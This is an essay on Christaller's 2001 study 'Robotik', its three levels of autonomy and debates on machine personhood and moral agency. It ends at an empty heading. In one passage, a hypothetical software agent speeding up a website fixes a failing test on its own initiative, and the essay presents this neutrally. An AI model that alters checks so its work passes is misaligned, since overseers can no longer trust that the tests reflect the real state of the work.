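# Thomas Christaller and the 2001 study "Robotik" on machine autonomy and human responsibility

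## Christaller, his view of AI, and the 2001 study

Thomas Christaller is a German computer scientist who worked on artificial intelligence (AI) and mobile robots. In 2001 he and seven co-authors published *Robotik. Perspektiven für menschliches Handeln in der zukünftigen Gesellschaft* (Robotics: prospects for human action in the future society), a study of how robots might change human life and who should be responsible for what robots do. The eight came from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and their fields ranged from neurosurgery to philosophy. They distinguished the autonomy of a machine, which steers itself within limits, from the autonomy of a person, who acts for reasons, and left moral responsibility with people. They concluded that robots must stay controllable, because people can only be responsible for what they can control.

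Christaller studied mathematics in Marburg and Bonn and earned his doctorate in computer science at Hamburg in 1986. He became professor of AI at Bielefeld in 1991 and head of the Fraunhofer Institute for Autonomous Intelligent Systems in 2001, according to the biographical note in *Die Zukunft des Menschen* (Akademie für Technikfolgenabschätzung in Baden-Württemberg, 2002), the proceedings of a congress where he spoke.

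From 2001 to 2007 he was also spokesman of a research programme on teams of mobile robots in changing surroundings, funded by the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft (DFG), the main German funder of academic research. Christaller (2002) reported in *DFG Priority Program RoboCup (SPP-1125)* that the programme began in June 2001 with 14 projects. It had close ties to RoboCup, the international competition in which robots play football. The DFG's *SPP 1125* eventually listed twenty projects. Christaller held two, one on fast robot teams and one on robots that cooperate outdoors. His work on robot football suggests the kind of problem he liked, since a player has to see, move and decide at the same time while opponents keep changing the situation. One group in the programme worked on robots that recognise the plans and intentions of unfamiliar robots.

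### Eight authors and an academy

Springer published the 280-page *Robotik*, by Christaller, Decker, Gilsbach and five others, in November 2001. The library of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) lists all eight names but dates the work 2002 and gives its title as *Perspektiven für menschliches Handeln in der zukünftigen Gesellschaft*. Three of the eight built robots: Christaller, Gerd Hirzinger of the DLR, and Gerhard Schweitzer of ETH Zürich. Joachim Gilsbach was a neurosurgeon in Aachen, Karl Lauterbach was a health economist in Cologne who much later became Germany's health minister, and Dieter Sturma is a philosopher. Erich Schweighofer's subjects are legal informatics and international and European law, according to the Österreichischer Rat für Robotik und Künstliche Intelligenz, an Austrian advisory council he later joined. Michael Decker's field is technology assessment, which studies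 a technology's likely consequences in order to advise on its use.

The chapters follow this spread of fields. The book opens with an introduction, continues with chapters on rational technology assessment, the foundations and visions of robotics, robotics and human action, law, and the health economics of robots and telematics in medicine, and ends with a summary and recommendations. The published table of contents lists no author for any chapter. Schweighofer may have written on law, Lauterbach on health economics and Sturma on human action, but this is a guess. The eight signed the book together, so a passage from it counts as their joint view unless someone shows otherwise.

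The study came out of the Europäische Akademie in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, south of Bonn. The academy's full name, given in the imprint of Decker (2007), *Angewandte interdisziplinäre Forschung in der Technikfolgenabschätzung*, describes its work as research into the consequences of scientific and technical developments. Its director at the time was the philosopher Carl Friedrich Gethmann. In 2001 the academy also published its own volume titled *Robotik* (2001), as no. 29 of its Graue Reihe, a series for current materials and documentation. It is unclear from the catalogue entry whether this volume is a short version of the Springer book.

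"Rational" in the title of the second chapter refers to the programme of rational technology assessment. In the academy's version, specialists from the relevant disciplines work out together what a technology will do and what ought to follow, and they give reasons that an outsider can check. They ask whether a use of the technology is acceptable on good grounds, which a survey of public acceptance cannot settle.

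Some in the field wanted to leave less to specialists. Ulrich Mack, managing director of the sister academy in Stuttgart, wrote in his preface to the 2002 proceedings that informed citizens should bring their own values, hopes and fears to such decisions. Decker moved some way in this direction. In his Vienna talk *Im Wettbewerb mit Robotern*, Decker (2017) still asked the specialists' questions of whether a robot can replace a person technically, economically, legally and ethically, which match the 2001 chapters rather closely. But he also wanted to involve future users early. In a project on technology for people with dementia, he started with ten days of silent observation, then held interviews with the people concerned and with managers, and group discussions with carers and relatives. Experts proposed devices only after that. This seems a real improvement on the 2001 method, because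 eight experts can work out how a robot affects liability law but are badly placed to know what a care home resident will put up with.

### What counts as a robot

Decker's talk also quotes the study's definition of robots as "sensorimotor machines for extending the human capacity to act" (p. 18). They consist of mechatronic components, sensors and computer-based control, and they differ from other machines in having more degrees of freedom and a greater variety and range of behaviour.

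"Sensorimotor" means the machine links sensing to movement. A camera or touch sensor takes a reading, a computer computes a response, and motors carry it out, which changes what the sensors pick up next. "Mechatronic" components, such as a joint with its own motor and control circuit, combine mechanical parts with electronics.

An object's degrees of freedom are the independent ways it can move. A door on its hinge has one. A solid object floating in space has six, three for its position and three for its orientation, which is why an industrial arm normally needs at least six joints to bring a tool to any point within its reach at any angle. The number of joints is a fair first measure of how hard a robot is to control, because each added joint multiplies the number of possible postures. If each joint could take only ten positions, six joints would allow a million postures, and thirty joints,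 a plausible number for a humanoid robot, would allow 10^30.

The definition refers to a "larger number" of degrees of freedom, but the eight authors did not say how many make a robot, so a dishwasher and a welding arm differ in degree. It does strictly exclude anything without sensors and motors, however clever its software. Christaller had been less strict in a handbook chapter also titled *Robotik*, in which he, Burgard and Knoll counted even abstract programs that search the World Wide Web among the things people associate with the word "robot". They wrote that all these things share the promise of taking over part of people's work.

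The most important words in the study's definition of a robot are "for extending the human capacity to act". Anyone who accepts them has already agreed that a robot is a means to human purposes. Under this definition, a machine that set its own ends would be a faulty robot or not a robot at all, rather than a robot with unusual rights. This is a legitimate way to define the term, and other writers found it useful. The article *Ethical Regulations on Robotics in Europe* adopts the definition in English almost unchanged. The study went on to recommend that people alone should decide what a robot is used for, but the definition cannot serve as evidence for that recommendation. The reason has to come from an account of what persons are and what machines lack.

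The word "extending" is also awkward to apply in practice. In his 2017 talk, Decker distinguished robots that supplement human work from robots that replace it. A robot arm that steadies a surgeon's hand plainly extends the surgeon's capacity to act. A robot that takes over a nurse's task is a less obvious case, because it may extend what the hospital can do while the nurse does less. The definition fits both cases only if it leaves open whose capacity grows.

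### The Stuttgart lecture

Eight months after the book appeared, Christaller set out his view of AI in a lecture at a congress on the future of humanity, held in Stuttgart on 8 and 9 July 2002 by the Akademie für Technikfolgenabschätzung in Baden-Württemberg. He spoke in a session on "the humanising of the machine". He had just returned from Fukuoka, Japan, where he had helped to organise the first RoboCup competition for humanoid robots.

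Christaller was not impressed by what such robots could do. He told the audience that Honda's Asimo walked at 20 centimetres per second, climbed stairs very slowly and could do nothing else, and that a human operator seemed to be steering it in many demonstrations. Cog, a robot torso that Rodney Brooks had built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was supposed to learn by watching people, but it had not done so, and programmers still had to prepare every movement with great care. Christaller thought a truly intelligent machine would hardly surprise the public after centuries of stories about golden servants, the Golem and Frankenstein. He suggested that this mood helped to explain the forecasts of Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who expected computers to match human intelligence within a few decades.

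The argument proper began with a textbook by Matt Ginsberg, who had defined AI as the construction of intelligent artefacts and compared it with building aircraft. Engineers had to find out which properties of birds mattered for flight, and they left out courtship, nests and eggs. Ginsberg held that AI could likewise leave out whatever humans do well that has no bearing on intelligence. More technically, he defined AI as the attempt to build physical symbol systems that reliably pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough that a judge takes it for a human.

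The phrase "physical symbol system" comes from a hypothesis of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI. Christaller reconstructed their reasoning as follows. A program runs on any computer whose hardware has certain general properties, so one can understand the program without studying the chip. The human brain, as the physical basis of intelligence, has comparable properties, so one can understand or build intelligence without studying the brain and treat it purely as software.

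Christaller asked what natural intelligence is and why it arose, rather than attacking either premise directly. He pointed out that nobody has ever observed intelligence in nature apart from a living body. This is a weak argument against Newell and Simon, because before the first aircraft nobody had observed powered flight apart from living bodies either, which was the point of Ginsberg's comparison. Christaller then gave his own account of natural intelligence, which is much more interesting.

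Christaller named two pressures that might have made animals intelligent. The first was a growing repertoire of behaviour. In animals like us, genes came to supply only a disposition to act, and learning fills in the details. His favourite example was greeting. People who meet seem bound to greet each other, but they may shake hands, embrace or kneel. The second pressure was living in a personal society, as primates do, where it matters a great deal which individual one is facing. Ants and bees live in anonymous societies, where they need only recognise a member of the colony. Both developments make it harder to predict what others will do next, and Christaller's central hypothesis was that what we ordinarily call intelligence is the ability to predict human behaviour well.

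To make this plausible, he asked his listeners to imagine cooking with their husband, wife or a good friend. They could picture what that person would do and was good at. He said he could not bear to watch his wife crack eggs with blunt objects, a story meant to show that even prejudices about a partner come true often enough to be useful. Turning to language, he said that about 60 percent of everyday conversation is gossip, meaning talk about the relations between people, mostly people who are not in the room. He thought tradition and culture came from the habit of telling stories about absent people, including the dead.

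Christaller relied for his view of children on Karl Grammer, who had studied kindergartens for about twelve years. Grammer described children as "social engineers" who spend most of their time tending their relationships and try above all to make their surroundings predictable. Christaller took that to include their social surroundings. He concluded that AI had started at the top end of intelligence, with chess, and had ignored what makes that level possible. He thought a child learning in kindergarten was a better model of human intelligence than chess.

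The lecture's theory that intelligence consists in predicting people's actions seems to conflict with "Robotik", which Christaller had just signed. "Robotik" describes persons as beings whose actions are unpredictable in principle. The two statements are compatible if good guesses about a friend in the kitchen are not predictions in the strict sense, but Christaller did not discuss this.

Research had for many years treated intelligence as purely a software problem. About a decade earlier, Christaller had come to see this as a dead end, because he believed software alone would never produce intelligence in the human sense. Robots might give a program something like our bodily basis, but in his view research on them was at the very beginning. He therefore concluded that Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec were wrong and had confused the development of technology with that of biological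 systems.

Burgard and colleagues trace the first verdict to the mid-1980s, when Brooks and others attacked the idea that logic alone could explain intelligence and began to build simple robots whose behaviour came from direct links between sensing and movement. On the second, Christaller had signed a more hopeful text, in which Burgard and colleagues noted that humanoid robots still lacked convincing hands, arms and legs, human-like perception and a lasting source of energy. But they found it "not difficult" to foresee that such machines would enter everyday life in the not too distant future, first for special tasks and then as increasingly versatile "machine slaves".

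### Ritter, Weizenbaum and the later record

Helge Ritter, who worked on neural computing at Bielefeld, replied first and agreed on many points. He said AI had run through evolution backwards. It began with chess and logic, which humans acquired last and do worst, and came only later to seeing and walking, which had taken by far the longest to evolve. He disagreed about bodies, arguing that a simulated robot can fit a simulated wheel to a simulated car, which is useful to a factory planning a new production line. Virtual robots do not wear out, engineers can rebuild them easily, and copies cost almost nothing. Ritter predicted that information would prove a more attractive raw material for robots than physical matter. He imagined "information robots" that would help people build bodies of knowledge as excavators help them build houses, and saw the first signs of them in internet search engines.

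Ritter shared Christaller's doubts about Kurzweil, but for a different reason. He thought it naive to wait for intelligence to emerge from faster processors alone. He expected surprises in AI similar to those in lighting after Edison, when progress came not just from more and bigger bulbs but from neon tubes, lasers and light-emitting diodes, each based on its own principle.

Ritter reached the same conclusion as the 2001 study about the purpose of robots, but by a different argument. Ritter reasoned that developers need money, that they get it by meeting demand, and that people want machines that complement their own abilities, so robots will almost inevitably become our helpers. The study had put this into a definition, while Ritter made it a prediction about markets, which has the advantage that it can turn out false. But a robot that helps its buyer can still be a nuisance or a danger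 to everyone else.

Joseph Weizenbaum had less patience with the whole discussion. He had written ELIZA, an early conversation program, in the 1960s and later became a critic of his own field. Ritter had praised dolls that laugh and cry, another of Brooks's projects, because children could practise caring for them. Weizenbaum called the idea a catastrophic mistake. He worried more about the picture of the human being as a machine. He allowed that it explains something on one level, but he argued that a human being is a social being, who is human partly because other humans treat him or her as one, and that nobody can assemble that from parts. He said that before people did terrible things to other people in the twentieth century, they had to see them as less than human. He warned that almost anything becomes possible again if we come to regard a human being as a mediocre variety of intelligent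 robot.

The warning alone does not refute the view that humans are machines, because a view can be dangerous and still be accurate. The argument depends on the claim about social treatment, which raises an uncomfortable question. If treatment by others helps to make someone human, what follows when people begin to treat a talking machine as one of themselves? Weizenbaum does not address this in his printed remarks.

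Christaller's verdict on software has aged badly. When Decker discussed AlphaGo in 2017, a program that learned to play the board game Go with deep neural networks, a defender could still reply that Go, like chess, was the wrong test. Large language models are harder to dismiss. They are programs without bodies that learn from vast amounts of text, and by 2026 they converse, translate and write software. Christaller's own theory makes it hard to reply that this is not intelligence as we understand it in humans. If intelligence is largely the prediction of people, and most talk is about people, then a written record of human talk is very suitable material for learning it. He seems to have been right that intelligence is largely about people, but wrong that it needs a body. His criticism of the older kind of AI, in which programmers wrote down symbols and rules by hand, holds up better, and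 Ritter's information robot is a fair sketch of what came instead.

Christaller was the better forecaster about machines with bodies, at least for the next fifteen years. In a 2017 talk, Decker still introduced humanoid robots mainly through what researchers hoped to gain from them. They hoped for machines that could use our tools and furniture, that laypeople could teach by demonstration, and that might help to explain human intelligence. The care technology in the same talk included a robot for emotional comfort and a trolley that drives itself to where nurses need it, which didn't need a human shape to be useful.

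## Three levels of autonomy

The eight-author study "Robotik" argues that people alone should decide what robots are for, and bases this on a division of autonomy into three levels. Decker quotes the passage, from page 126, in his 2017 talk.

The first level, technical autonomy, is a property of machines whose complex automation has "technically induced degrees of freedom". These machines can steer themselves and carry out actions within certain ranges of movement.

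"Robotik" treats the second level, personal autonomy, as autonomy proper. It is the ability of persons to take up attitudes spontaneously and to act in ways that nobody can predict, even in principle. These actions take place "in the space of reasons", but they need not be moral or, in the narrower sense, reasonable. The study's typical example is a life plan, in the sense of second-order wishes and interests. A second-order wish is a wish about one's own wishes, such as a smoker's wish to stop wanting cigarettes.

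At the third level, ideal autonomy, persons act solely on moral grounds. They follow Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. Under ideal conditions, their actions would fit together into a single whole. "Robotik" names two models: Rousseau's social contract, in which citizens obey only laws they have made together, and Kant's kingdom of ends, in which every rational being makes the moral law for all and never treats another merely as a means. No actual society works like this, and the level seems to be included mainly to keep morality out of the definition of personal autonomy.

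### The space of reasons

The phrase "space of reasons" comes from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. In his 1956 essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind", Sellars argued that when we call a state of mind knowledge, we not only describe it but also place it among the things that a person can justify. A thermostat and a person may both respond to a temperature of 15 degrees. If asked why she thinks the room is cold, the person may point to a thermometer, or admit that she has a fever and withdraw the claim. The thermostat's response can be explained only by its causes, such as a metal strip that bent and closed a circuit.

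Sellars was writing about knowledge, and the 2001 study applies his idea to action. When someone closes a window, a physiologist can explain the movement by tracing the signals from brain to hand. "Because the baby is asleep" is a different kind of explanation, since other people can dispute whether it is a good reason. Sturma may have brought the phrase to the study, since he contrasted reasons with causes in his own essays in 2003 and 2004, which Shala discusses in the Karlsruhe thesis *Die Autonomie des Menschen und der Maschine* (2014).

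A person can have personal autonomy even when their reasons are bad. A bank robber who spends a year planning a robbery is fully autonomous in this sense, and so is someone who ignores all advice and gives up a secure job to breed snails.

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argue the opposite, that the robber is not autonomous. In their view, an action is autonomous only if the agent's reasons can explain it, and incoherent reasons explain nothing. They argue that ethical principles are simply conditions for reasons to be coherent. Someone who lies because it is convenient must accept that reason as valid for everybody. But if everybody lied when it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies and lying would be pointless. Hooker and Kim conclude that the liar's reasons contradict themselves and that the lie is mere behaviour.

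This is hard to accept. "She lied because it was convenient" explains the lie well. If the lie were mere behaviour, like Hooker and Kim's example of a hiccup, it would be odd to blame her for it. In the 2001 scheme, a person can be both autonomous and wicked, so the problem doesn't arise.

Technical and personal autonomy differ in kind. Adding a joint to a robot gives it more possible movements, and adding a sensor lets it fit its movements to more situations. Causes alone still fully explain what the improved robot does. No such addition lets the robot justify a movement, so more degrees of freedom cannot make it a person.

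The argument is sound, but it shows only that counting degrees of freedom is the wrong way to look for a person. It does not show that a machine can never act for reasons, because human behaviour has causes too. Hooker and Kim mention brain scans that detect changes a few seconds before someone decides to move a finger. They answer that an action can be explained both by causes and by reasons, while a mosquito's bite can be explained only by causes. That definition does not limit action to humans, and even Sturma, writing on his own, did not rule out artificial persons.

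### One word for people and machines

Christaller returned to the subject in 2003, when he and the sociologist Josef Wehner wrote the introduction to the volume *Autonome Maschinen*. According to Shala, they saw a dilemma in using the word "autonomy" for both people and machines. Doing so means either simplifying human autonomy until the definition also fits a machine, or keeping the full human meaning and crediting the machine with abilities it lacks, since it has no consciousness or mental states.

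Both mistakes are easy to make. If autonomy only means completing a task without help, a patient who refuses an operation is no more autonomous than a robot vacuum cleaner. Kaeser (2004) gives examples of the other mistake in *Autonome Artefakte*, noting that people had long spoken loosely of automata that "decide", "plan" and "foresee".

Wiegerling (2024), in *Technische Autonomie und das Problem der Widerständigkeit*, would solve the problem by no longer calling machines autonomous. He argues that it is strictly false to call technology autonomous as long as it serves as a tool, and that an autonomous machine would have to pursue its own ends and sometimes refuse its services. Dropping the word would be cleaner, but engineers have used it since at least the 1980s and are unlikely to stop. A milder remedy is to add a qualifier, as Shala found in a 2011 article on assistive robots by David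 Feil-Seifer and Maja Matarić, who kept "autonomy" for patients and wrote "robot autonomy" for the machines.

The 2001 study's labels do the same job, and they resolve Christaller and Wehner's dilemma as long as people remember to use them. The numbering works less well because the German word for "level", *Stufe*, also means a stair. This suggests, contrary to the intended meaning, that a machine could climb from the first level to the second by getting better at what it already does.

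### Rival technical definitions

Engineers have mostly defined autonomy without mentioning reasons. In *Autonomy and Control in Animals and Robots*, the first chapter of a robotics textbook, Bekey (2005) calls a system autonomous if it can operate in the real world "without any form of external control" for extended periods. He bases this on living things, which find what they need, maintain themselves and adapt within limits. Bekey judged that most robots of his day were not fully autonomous because they could cope only with highly structured surroundings, but he considered small teams of football robots at RoboCup fully autonomous.

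Under this definition, autonomy is a matter of degree and has little to do with personal autonomy. An earthworm easily qualifies as autonomous, while a patient on a ventilator does not, even though she may be able to decide about her own treatment.

Tim Smithers wanted the word "autonomous" to mean more. He explained why in a 1992 conversation printed in Steels (1995), *When are robots intelligent autonomous agents?*, and quoted by Shala. An automatic system regulates itself, but under laws that someone else built into it, as a thermostat holds the temperature its owner set. An autonomous system also governs itself, because it develops the laws and strategies by which it regulates its behaviour.

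Smithers (1997), in *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, complained that AI and robotics researchers used "autonomous" so loosely that they had lost a concept they needed. He thought robots would have to make their own laws to cope with the places where people live, which are stable on a large scale but full of small surprises. He also thought autonomy is essentially the same concept in biology, philosophy, ethics and law. If he is right, the 2001 study was wrong to divide the concept, and a robot that made its own laws would be autonomous in the same sense as a citizen.

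But "law" seems to mean two things here. A strategy that a robot develops through trial and error is a regularity in its behaviour, whereas a citizen can break a law she gives herself and then reproach herself for breaking it. Smithers would need a further argument to get from the first sense to the second.

Shala reports that Mathias Gutmann and two colleagues proposed four stages in 2011. The first is a mere instrument, such as a hammer. The second is a machine, such as a car with a warning system, and the third is an automated device, such as a lift. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Autonomous Systems* also uses the lift as its example of automation, and adds that lifts once had human operators. The fourth stage is an autonomous system, which itself determines which functions to carry out in a given context and how. The user might only set the goal.

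Gutmann and colleagues held that users set the ends completely only at the first two stages, and that their say over ends shrinks at each stage, starting with automation. This appears to conflict with the 2001 study, which held that setting ends should be left to people. The two positions are compatible if the study referred to the final purpose and Gutmann and colleagues to the intermediate ends on the way to it.

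In the handbook article *Autonomie*, Gottschalk-Mazouz (2019) sorted the technical definitions into three groups. The first is about working without outside supplies, guidance or intervention, the second about adapting to different surroundings and tasks, and the third about learning and the ability to surprise us. He gave them all a common form: x is autonomous in respects a under conditions b, where people usually leave b unsaid. A robot lawnmower, for instance, is autonomous in its steering, provided someone has marked the edge of the lawn and charged the battery. This form is useful because much of the dispute over whether a machine is "really" autonomous disappears once a and b are stated.

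### A welding arm, a hospital cart and a software agent

Bekey describes early industrial arms as having no sensors and carrying out a preprogrammed task. A welding arm of that type does not meet the study's definition of a robot. If it had a camera that finds the seam and a program that corrects the arm's path by a few millimetres, it would have technical autonomy, though very little. Smithers would call it self-regulating, and it would fit the automated stage in Gutmann's series.

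A hospital cart that picks its own route has more autonomy. Suppose its map lists an estimated travel time for every stretch of corridor, and its computer chooses the route with the lowest total. If the laser scanner detects a bed in the way, the program raises the time for that stretch and calculates again. A nurse might explain that the cart took the lift "because the corridor was blocked", which sounds like a reason. But the cart cannot judge whether a patient's sleep matters more than speed. For noise to affect the route, somebody would have to put a number for it into the map.

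Shala reports a measure by the roboticist Sebastian Thrun that relates how much a robot's surroundings can vary to how long it runs between failures. The cart does far better than the arm on this measure because people often walk in front of it. In Gutmann's series, the cart falls between automation and autonomy, since it determines how to deliver the linen but not whether to do something else.

A software agent of 2026 is harder to classify. One that runs on a large language model might be given the task of making a company's website load faster. It measures the loading times, finds that large images slow the site down, and sets itself the subgoal of compressing them. When a test then fails, it sets itself another subgoal, repairing the test. Nobody listed these steps in advance. The agent fits Gutmann's last stage and comes closest of the three to what Smithers had in mind.

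The software agent has no motors, so it is not a robot under the study's definition. Bekey would have called it a "softbot". It has technical autonomy only if the "ranges of movement" in the definition of that term are interpreted broadly enough to include files and websites. Even then, it has only technical autonomy, because the company set the goal and, according to the study, a program that selects a step because it leads to a goal is not yet acting for a reason.

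Shala argued that an industrial robot might improve its own functions until people could no longer follow them, but would not turn itself into a service robot, partly because its body is unsuited to that work. A software agent doesn't have this physical limit, so the same model can repair a website and then draft a tenancy agreement, although someone else has to supply the goal in both cases.

### Unpredictability

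The agent appears to have one mark of personal autonomy, because its developers often cannot tell which subgoal it will choose. Decker described the same effect in the Go program AlphaGo, which trained on 30 million moves by human players and then played thousands of games against itself. It later made winning moves that professionals at first took for mistakes.

The study's definition is stricter, since it refers to actions that nobody can predict even in principle. A program normally doesn't meet it, because one could predict the program's actions by first running a copy with the same settings, inputs and random numbers, which nobody can do with a person.

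This defence is weak. If the agent drew its random numbers from radioactive decay, its choices would be unpredictable in principle on the usual reading of quantum physics, but nobody would think this made it a person. A reliable friend who has promised to come is easy to predict because she acts for reasons. Unpredictability is therefore a poor mark of personal autonomy, and the study would have been better without it.

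Gottschalk-Mazouz lists four types of test that philosophers use for personal autonomy: whether someone's attitudes fit together, for instance with her second-order wishes; whether she can justify herself against objections; whether she responds to the process of reasoning; and whether certain causes that would undermine her self-determination are absent. The 2001 definition mixes several of these tests but relies mostly on reasons. Its reference to life plans belongs with the first test, its space of reasons belongs with the second, and its mention of unpredictability is close to the last.

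The scheme thus puts the software agent at the same level as the welding arm, however unpredictable the agent may be. This makes sense for deciding who acts for reasons, since it would be absurd to move a machine up a level for being erratic. But it is a serious flaw in a guide to handling machines, because the definition of technical autonomy does not distinguish an arm that a fence makes safe from an agent whose next step its own makers cannot foresee. There was reason to draw this distinction, since "Robotik" itself made predictability a condition of human responsibility.

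"Robotik" does recognize that learning machines need special treatment. According to Gottschalk-Mazouz, it holds that robots should indicate what they are about to do, make clear to users that they learn during use, and keep an internal record of what they learn. It treats these as accompanying measures and does not change the definition. Gutmann's stages would add the missing divisions without changing the boundary between machines and persons.

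That border also has a weakness, because "Robotik" defines personal autonomy as an ability of persons. A machine therefore cannot have it unless it already counts as a person, and the passage contains no test for that. Few machines in 2001 made such a test necessary. But if a user asks the 2026 agent why it compressed the images, it will offer a reason, and it may change its plan if the user objects. Shala would call this "as-if autonomy", a simulation of the human kind. She may be right, but the three levels don't provide a way to decide.

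Decker presented all three levels again in 2017 and still did not move learning machines up to the second. He treated their unexpected behavior as a matter for technology assessment and asked in which uses people should accept it. One of his options was to let machines learn only in the laboratory. Another was to let them learn in the background during use, but apply the results only after someone had assessed them at the next service. This second option would suit the hospital cart, which needs servicing anyway, but would help less with the software agent, which can surprise its users by combining things it learned long before they switched it on.

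## Whether a machine can be a moral agent

A moral agent is a being that can have duties and deserve praise or blame for what it does. A moral patient is a being to which others owe moral concern. A baby is a patient but not an agent, because everyone has a duty not to harm it but nobody blames it for crying at night. As Loh explains in *Roboterethik*, moral agents are a smaller group within moral patients. A robot might therefore deserve some protection and still be incapable of doing wrong.

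It is less clear what a being needs to be a moral agent. Windisch's *Roboter als moral agents und das Kriterium der moralischen Verantwortung* (2019) lists responsibility, autonomy, rationality, personhood and intentionality among the proposed criteria. It also quotes the philosopher David Gunkel, who found the concept so muddled that he could no longer tell whether humans are moral agents.

"Robotik" reserved moral agency for persons, but its three levels of autonomy included no test of who is a person. Sturma, one of its eight authors, offered such a test in 2003, in an essay on persons, AI and robotics for Christaller's volume *Autonome Maschinen*. Shala quotes the essay's main passages. Sturma wrote it without the other seven, so the argument is his own.

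### Sturma's argument

As Shala presents it, the argument has roughly these steps:

1. A being is autonomous only if it applies to itself a law that it represents to itself.
2. To do this, it must be able to grasp reasons and step back from its inclinations. It must also be able to generalise, draw distinctions and act on the basis of reasons.
3. Machines make only automated, syntactic moves. They do not understand what their symbols mean, and they cannot refer to themselves.
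4. Machines therefore have no autonomy in the literal sense. They only behave as if they had it.

Sturma took from Kant the view that only rational beings can act on their idea of a law. A stone falls in accordance with a law but has no idea of it. A woman who finds a wallet may take it to the police, even though she wants to keep the money, because she remembers that people should return lost property and sees that this rule applies to her. For Kant, only rational beings can have moral duties, so an argument about autonomy is also an argument about moral agency.

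A "syntactic" move depends only on the form of the symbols. A pocket calculator turns "2 + 2" into "4" whether its user is counting apples or missiles. Shala puts "as-if autonomy" in quotation marks without a page number, so the phrase may be hers rather than Sturma's. He did write about autonomy "in the non-figurative sense", which for him involved consciousness, intelligence, intentionality, will, reflection, decision, action and a presence in the space of reasons. Intentionality here means that a mental state is about something, as a hope is about what one hopes for.

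Sturma also distinguished "weak" from "thick" descriptions of human life. A weak description uses only data that an outside observer can collect, while a thick description includes what makes someone a participant in a form of life, which an outsider cannot observe. A camera in a cemetery could record that a man puts six tulips on the same stone every fourth of March. "He is mourning his wife" is a thick description, and understanding it requires knowing what it is to love someone and lose her.

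Shala accepts this distinction. She thinks people who build robots use words such as "autonomy" and "intelligence" only as weak descriptions, and that they work with a simplified picture of humans as systems with inputs and outputs.

The distinction is useful, but if outsiders cannot observe what makes someone a participant, they cannot prove by observing a machine that it is not one. Sturma needs a separate reason to exclude machines, and only the premise about syntax provides one.

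The premise about inclinations is odd for a different reason, since a lack of temptation does not prove that a being cannot grasp reasons. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, argues that Kant would not have accepted machines as moral in his strict sense, partly because they may have no inclinations to step back from. But Kant also described a "holy will", which he considered perfectly rational. Such a will has no inclinations that conflict with the moral law and does what is right without needing a command.

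### Persons without human bodies

Sturma added that persons need not belong to the species Homo sapiens, and that an artificial system meeting all the conditions would count as a person. But he also held that persons need a specific kind of body.

In *Person und Menschenrechte*, Sturma (2005) explained the first point more fully. "Human" describes a biological nature, while "person" describes abilities that depend on culture. Not all humans are persons, and not all persons have to be human. He mentioned great apes and future robots as possible cases, but warned that so far we can be sure enough of personhood only in humans.

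He also held that living beings can have rights without being persons. Someone with advanced dementia, for example, may no longer be a person in his sense, but does not lose all protection for that reason.

According to Sturma, under favourable conditions we recognise persons by their bodies, emotions, self-consciousness, language and ability to tell better conduct from worse. Persons feel remorse and shame, and they are indignant only at other persons. People also get angry at machines, but few expect an apology from them.

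Sturma argued that a person needs a body because the body already expresses attitudes to the world, for instance when someone flinches or turns away. Shala doubts that the concept of a person needs to be tied to a particular kind of body. She has a good case, since a man who is paralysed except for his eyelids expresses very little through his body but is as much a person as before.

Sturma could answer that the man still feels his body and once learned through it what pain, effort and affection are. This defence is better, but it makes the body a condition for learning certain things. Whether a being could learn them some other way is an open question, as is Christaller's claim that intelligence needs a body. In 2005 Sturma still called the body a necessary condition of personal life, but he only conjectured that our kind of embodiment might be the model for all persons.

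### Did Sturma exclude machines in advance?

Shala's more serious objection is that no machine could pass Sturma's test. Sturma treats being a person as the result of a human being's experience of herself and of the world she lives in, and a machine cannot have had a human life. Shala concludes that personhood could never serve as a criterion for deciding whether a machine is equal to a human, because Sturma denies machines a place in the space of reasons from the outset.

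This is only partly fair. Sturma defines autonomy without reference to what a being is made of. He excludes machines because, he claims, they only make syntactic moves. If that claim turned out to be false for some machine, his definition would include it.

His account of the origin of the space of reasons does not rule this out either. He described this space as the result of a long process in which humans turned their natural history into cultural history, and each child has to grow into it. A machine might conceivably enter it through training. Loh suggests, with some exaggeration, that one could see programming as a "hard" form of upbringing and upbringing as a very "soft" form of programming.

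But Shala is right that Sturma left no way to find out whether a machine has the decisive features, since according to Sturma they can't be observed from outside. We get around this with other people by assuming that they are like us, but whether a machine is like us is the question in dispute.

Sturma may never have answered her. The recent titles listed in IxTheo, a theological bibliography, under *Sturma, Dieter 1953-* concern self-consciousness, bioethics, and reason and freedom. His 2005 essay predates her thesis and gives only part of a reply. In it, he allows that robots could in principle be moral agents and urges caution in practice, but he doesn't say what evidence would justify accepting one as such.

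Seng (2023), in *Zur Ethik künstlicher Intelligenz*, discusses a proposal for avoiding this problem by David Levy, who writes about robots. Levy proposed that if a machine behaves in a way we normally regard as a product of consciousness, we should accept that it is conscious, "whatever consciousness might be". Seng replies that we cannot recognise the signs of something if we do not know what it is, and that a system might merely imitate consciousness. But she is wary of definitions that deny machines consciousness in advance, because they can discriminate against humans who lack it.

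### Symbols and meaning

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known defence of the premise about syntax, and Shala uses it to support her talk of as-if autonomy. Searle argued that a program consists entirely of rules for handling symbols by their form, that minds have contents, and that form alone is not enough for content. He concluded that running a program is not enough for having a mind.

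His Chinese room thought experiment is meant to make this vivid. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives slips of paper with Chinese characters. He follows instructions for matching characters to one another and hands out sensible replies. People outside believe someone in the room understands Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word.

A common answer to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man in the room is only one part of the system. A Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though no single nerve cell in the speaker's brain does. Searle replied that the man could memorise all the instructions and still understand no Chinese. Each side finds its own intuition obvious, so the example seems to illustrate the disagreement more than settle it.

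Shala has a different worry. Searle held that processes in the brain cause all mental states, and he later called brains machines. If so, biologists might one day explain how the brain produces understanding, and engineers might copy it. She describes his position as playing for time against biochemical research. Her objection does not show that programs alone can understand, but it does mean that Searle's argument is about programs and not every possible machine, whereas Sturma's conclusion was about machines in general.

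### Moral agents without minds

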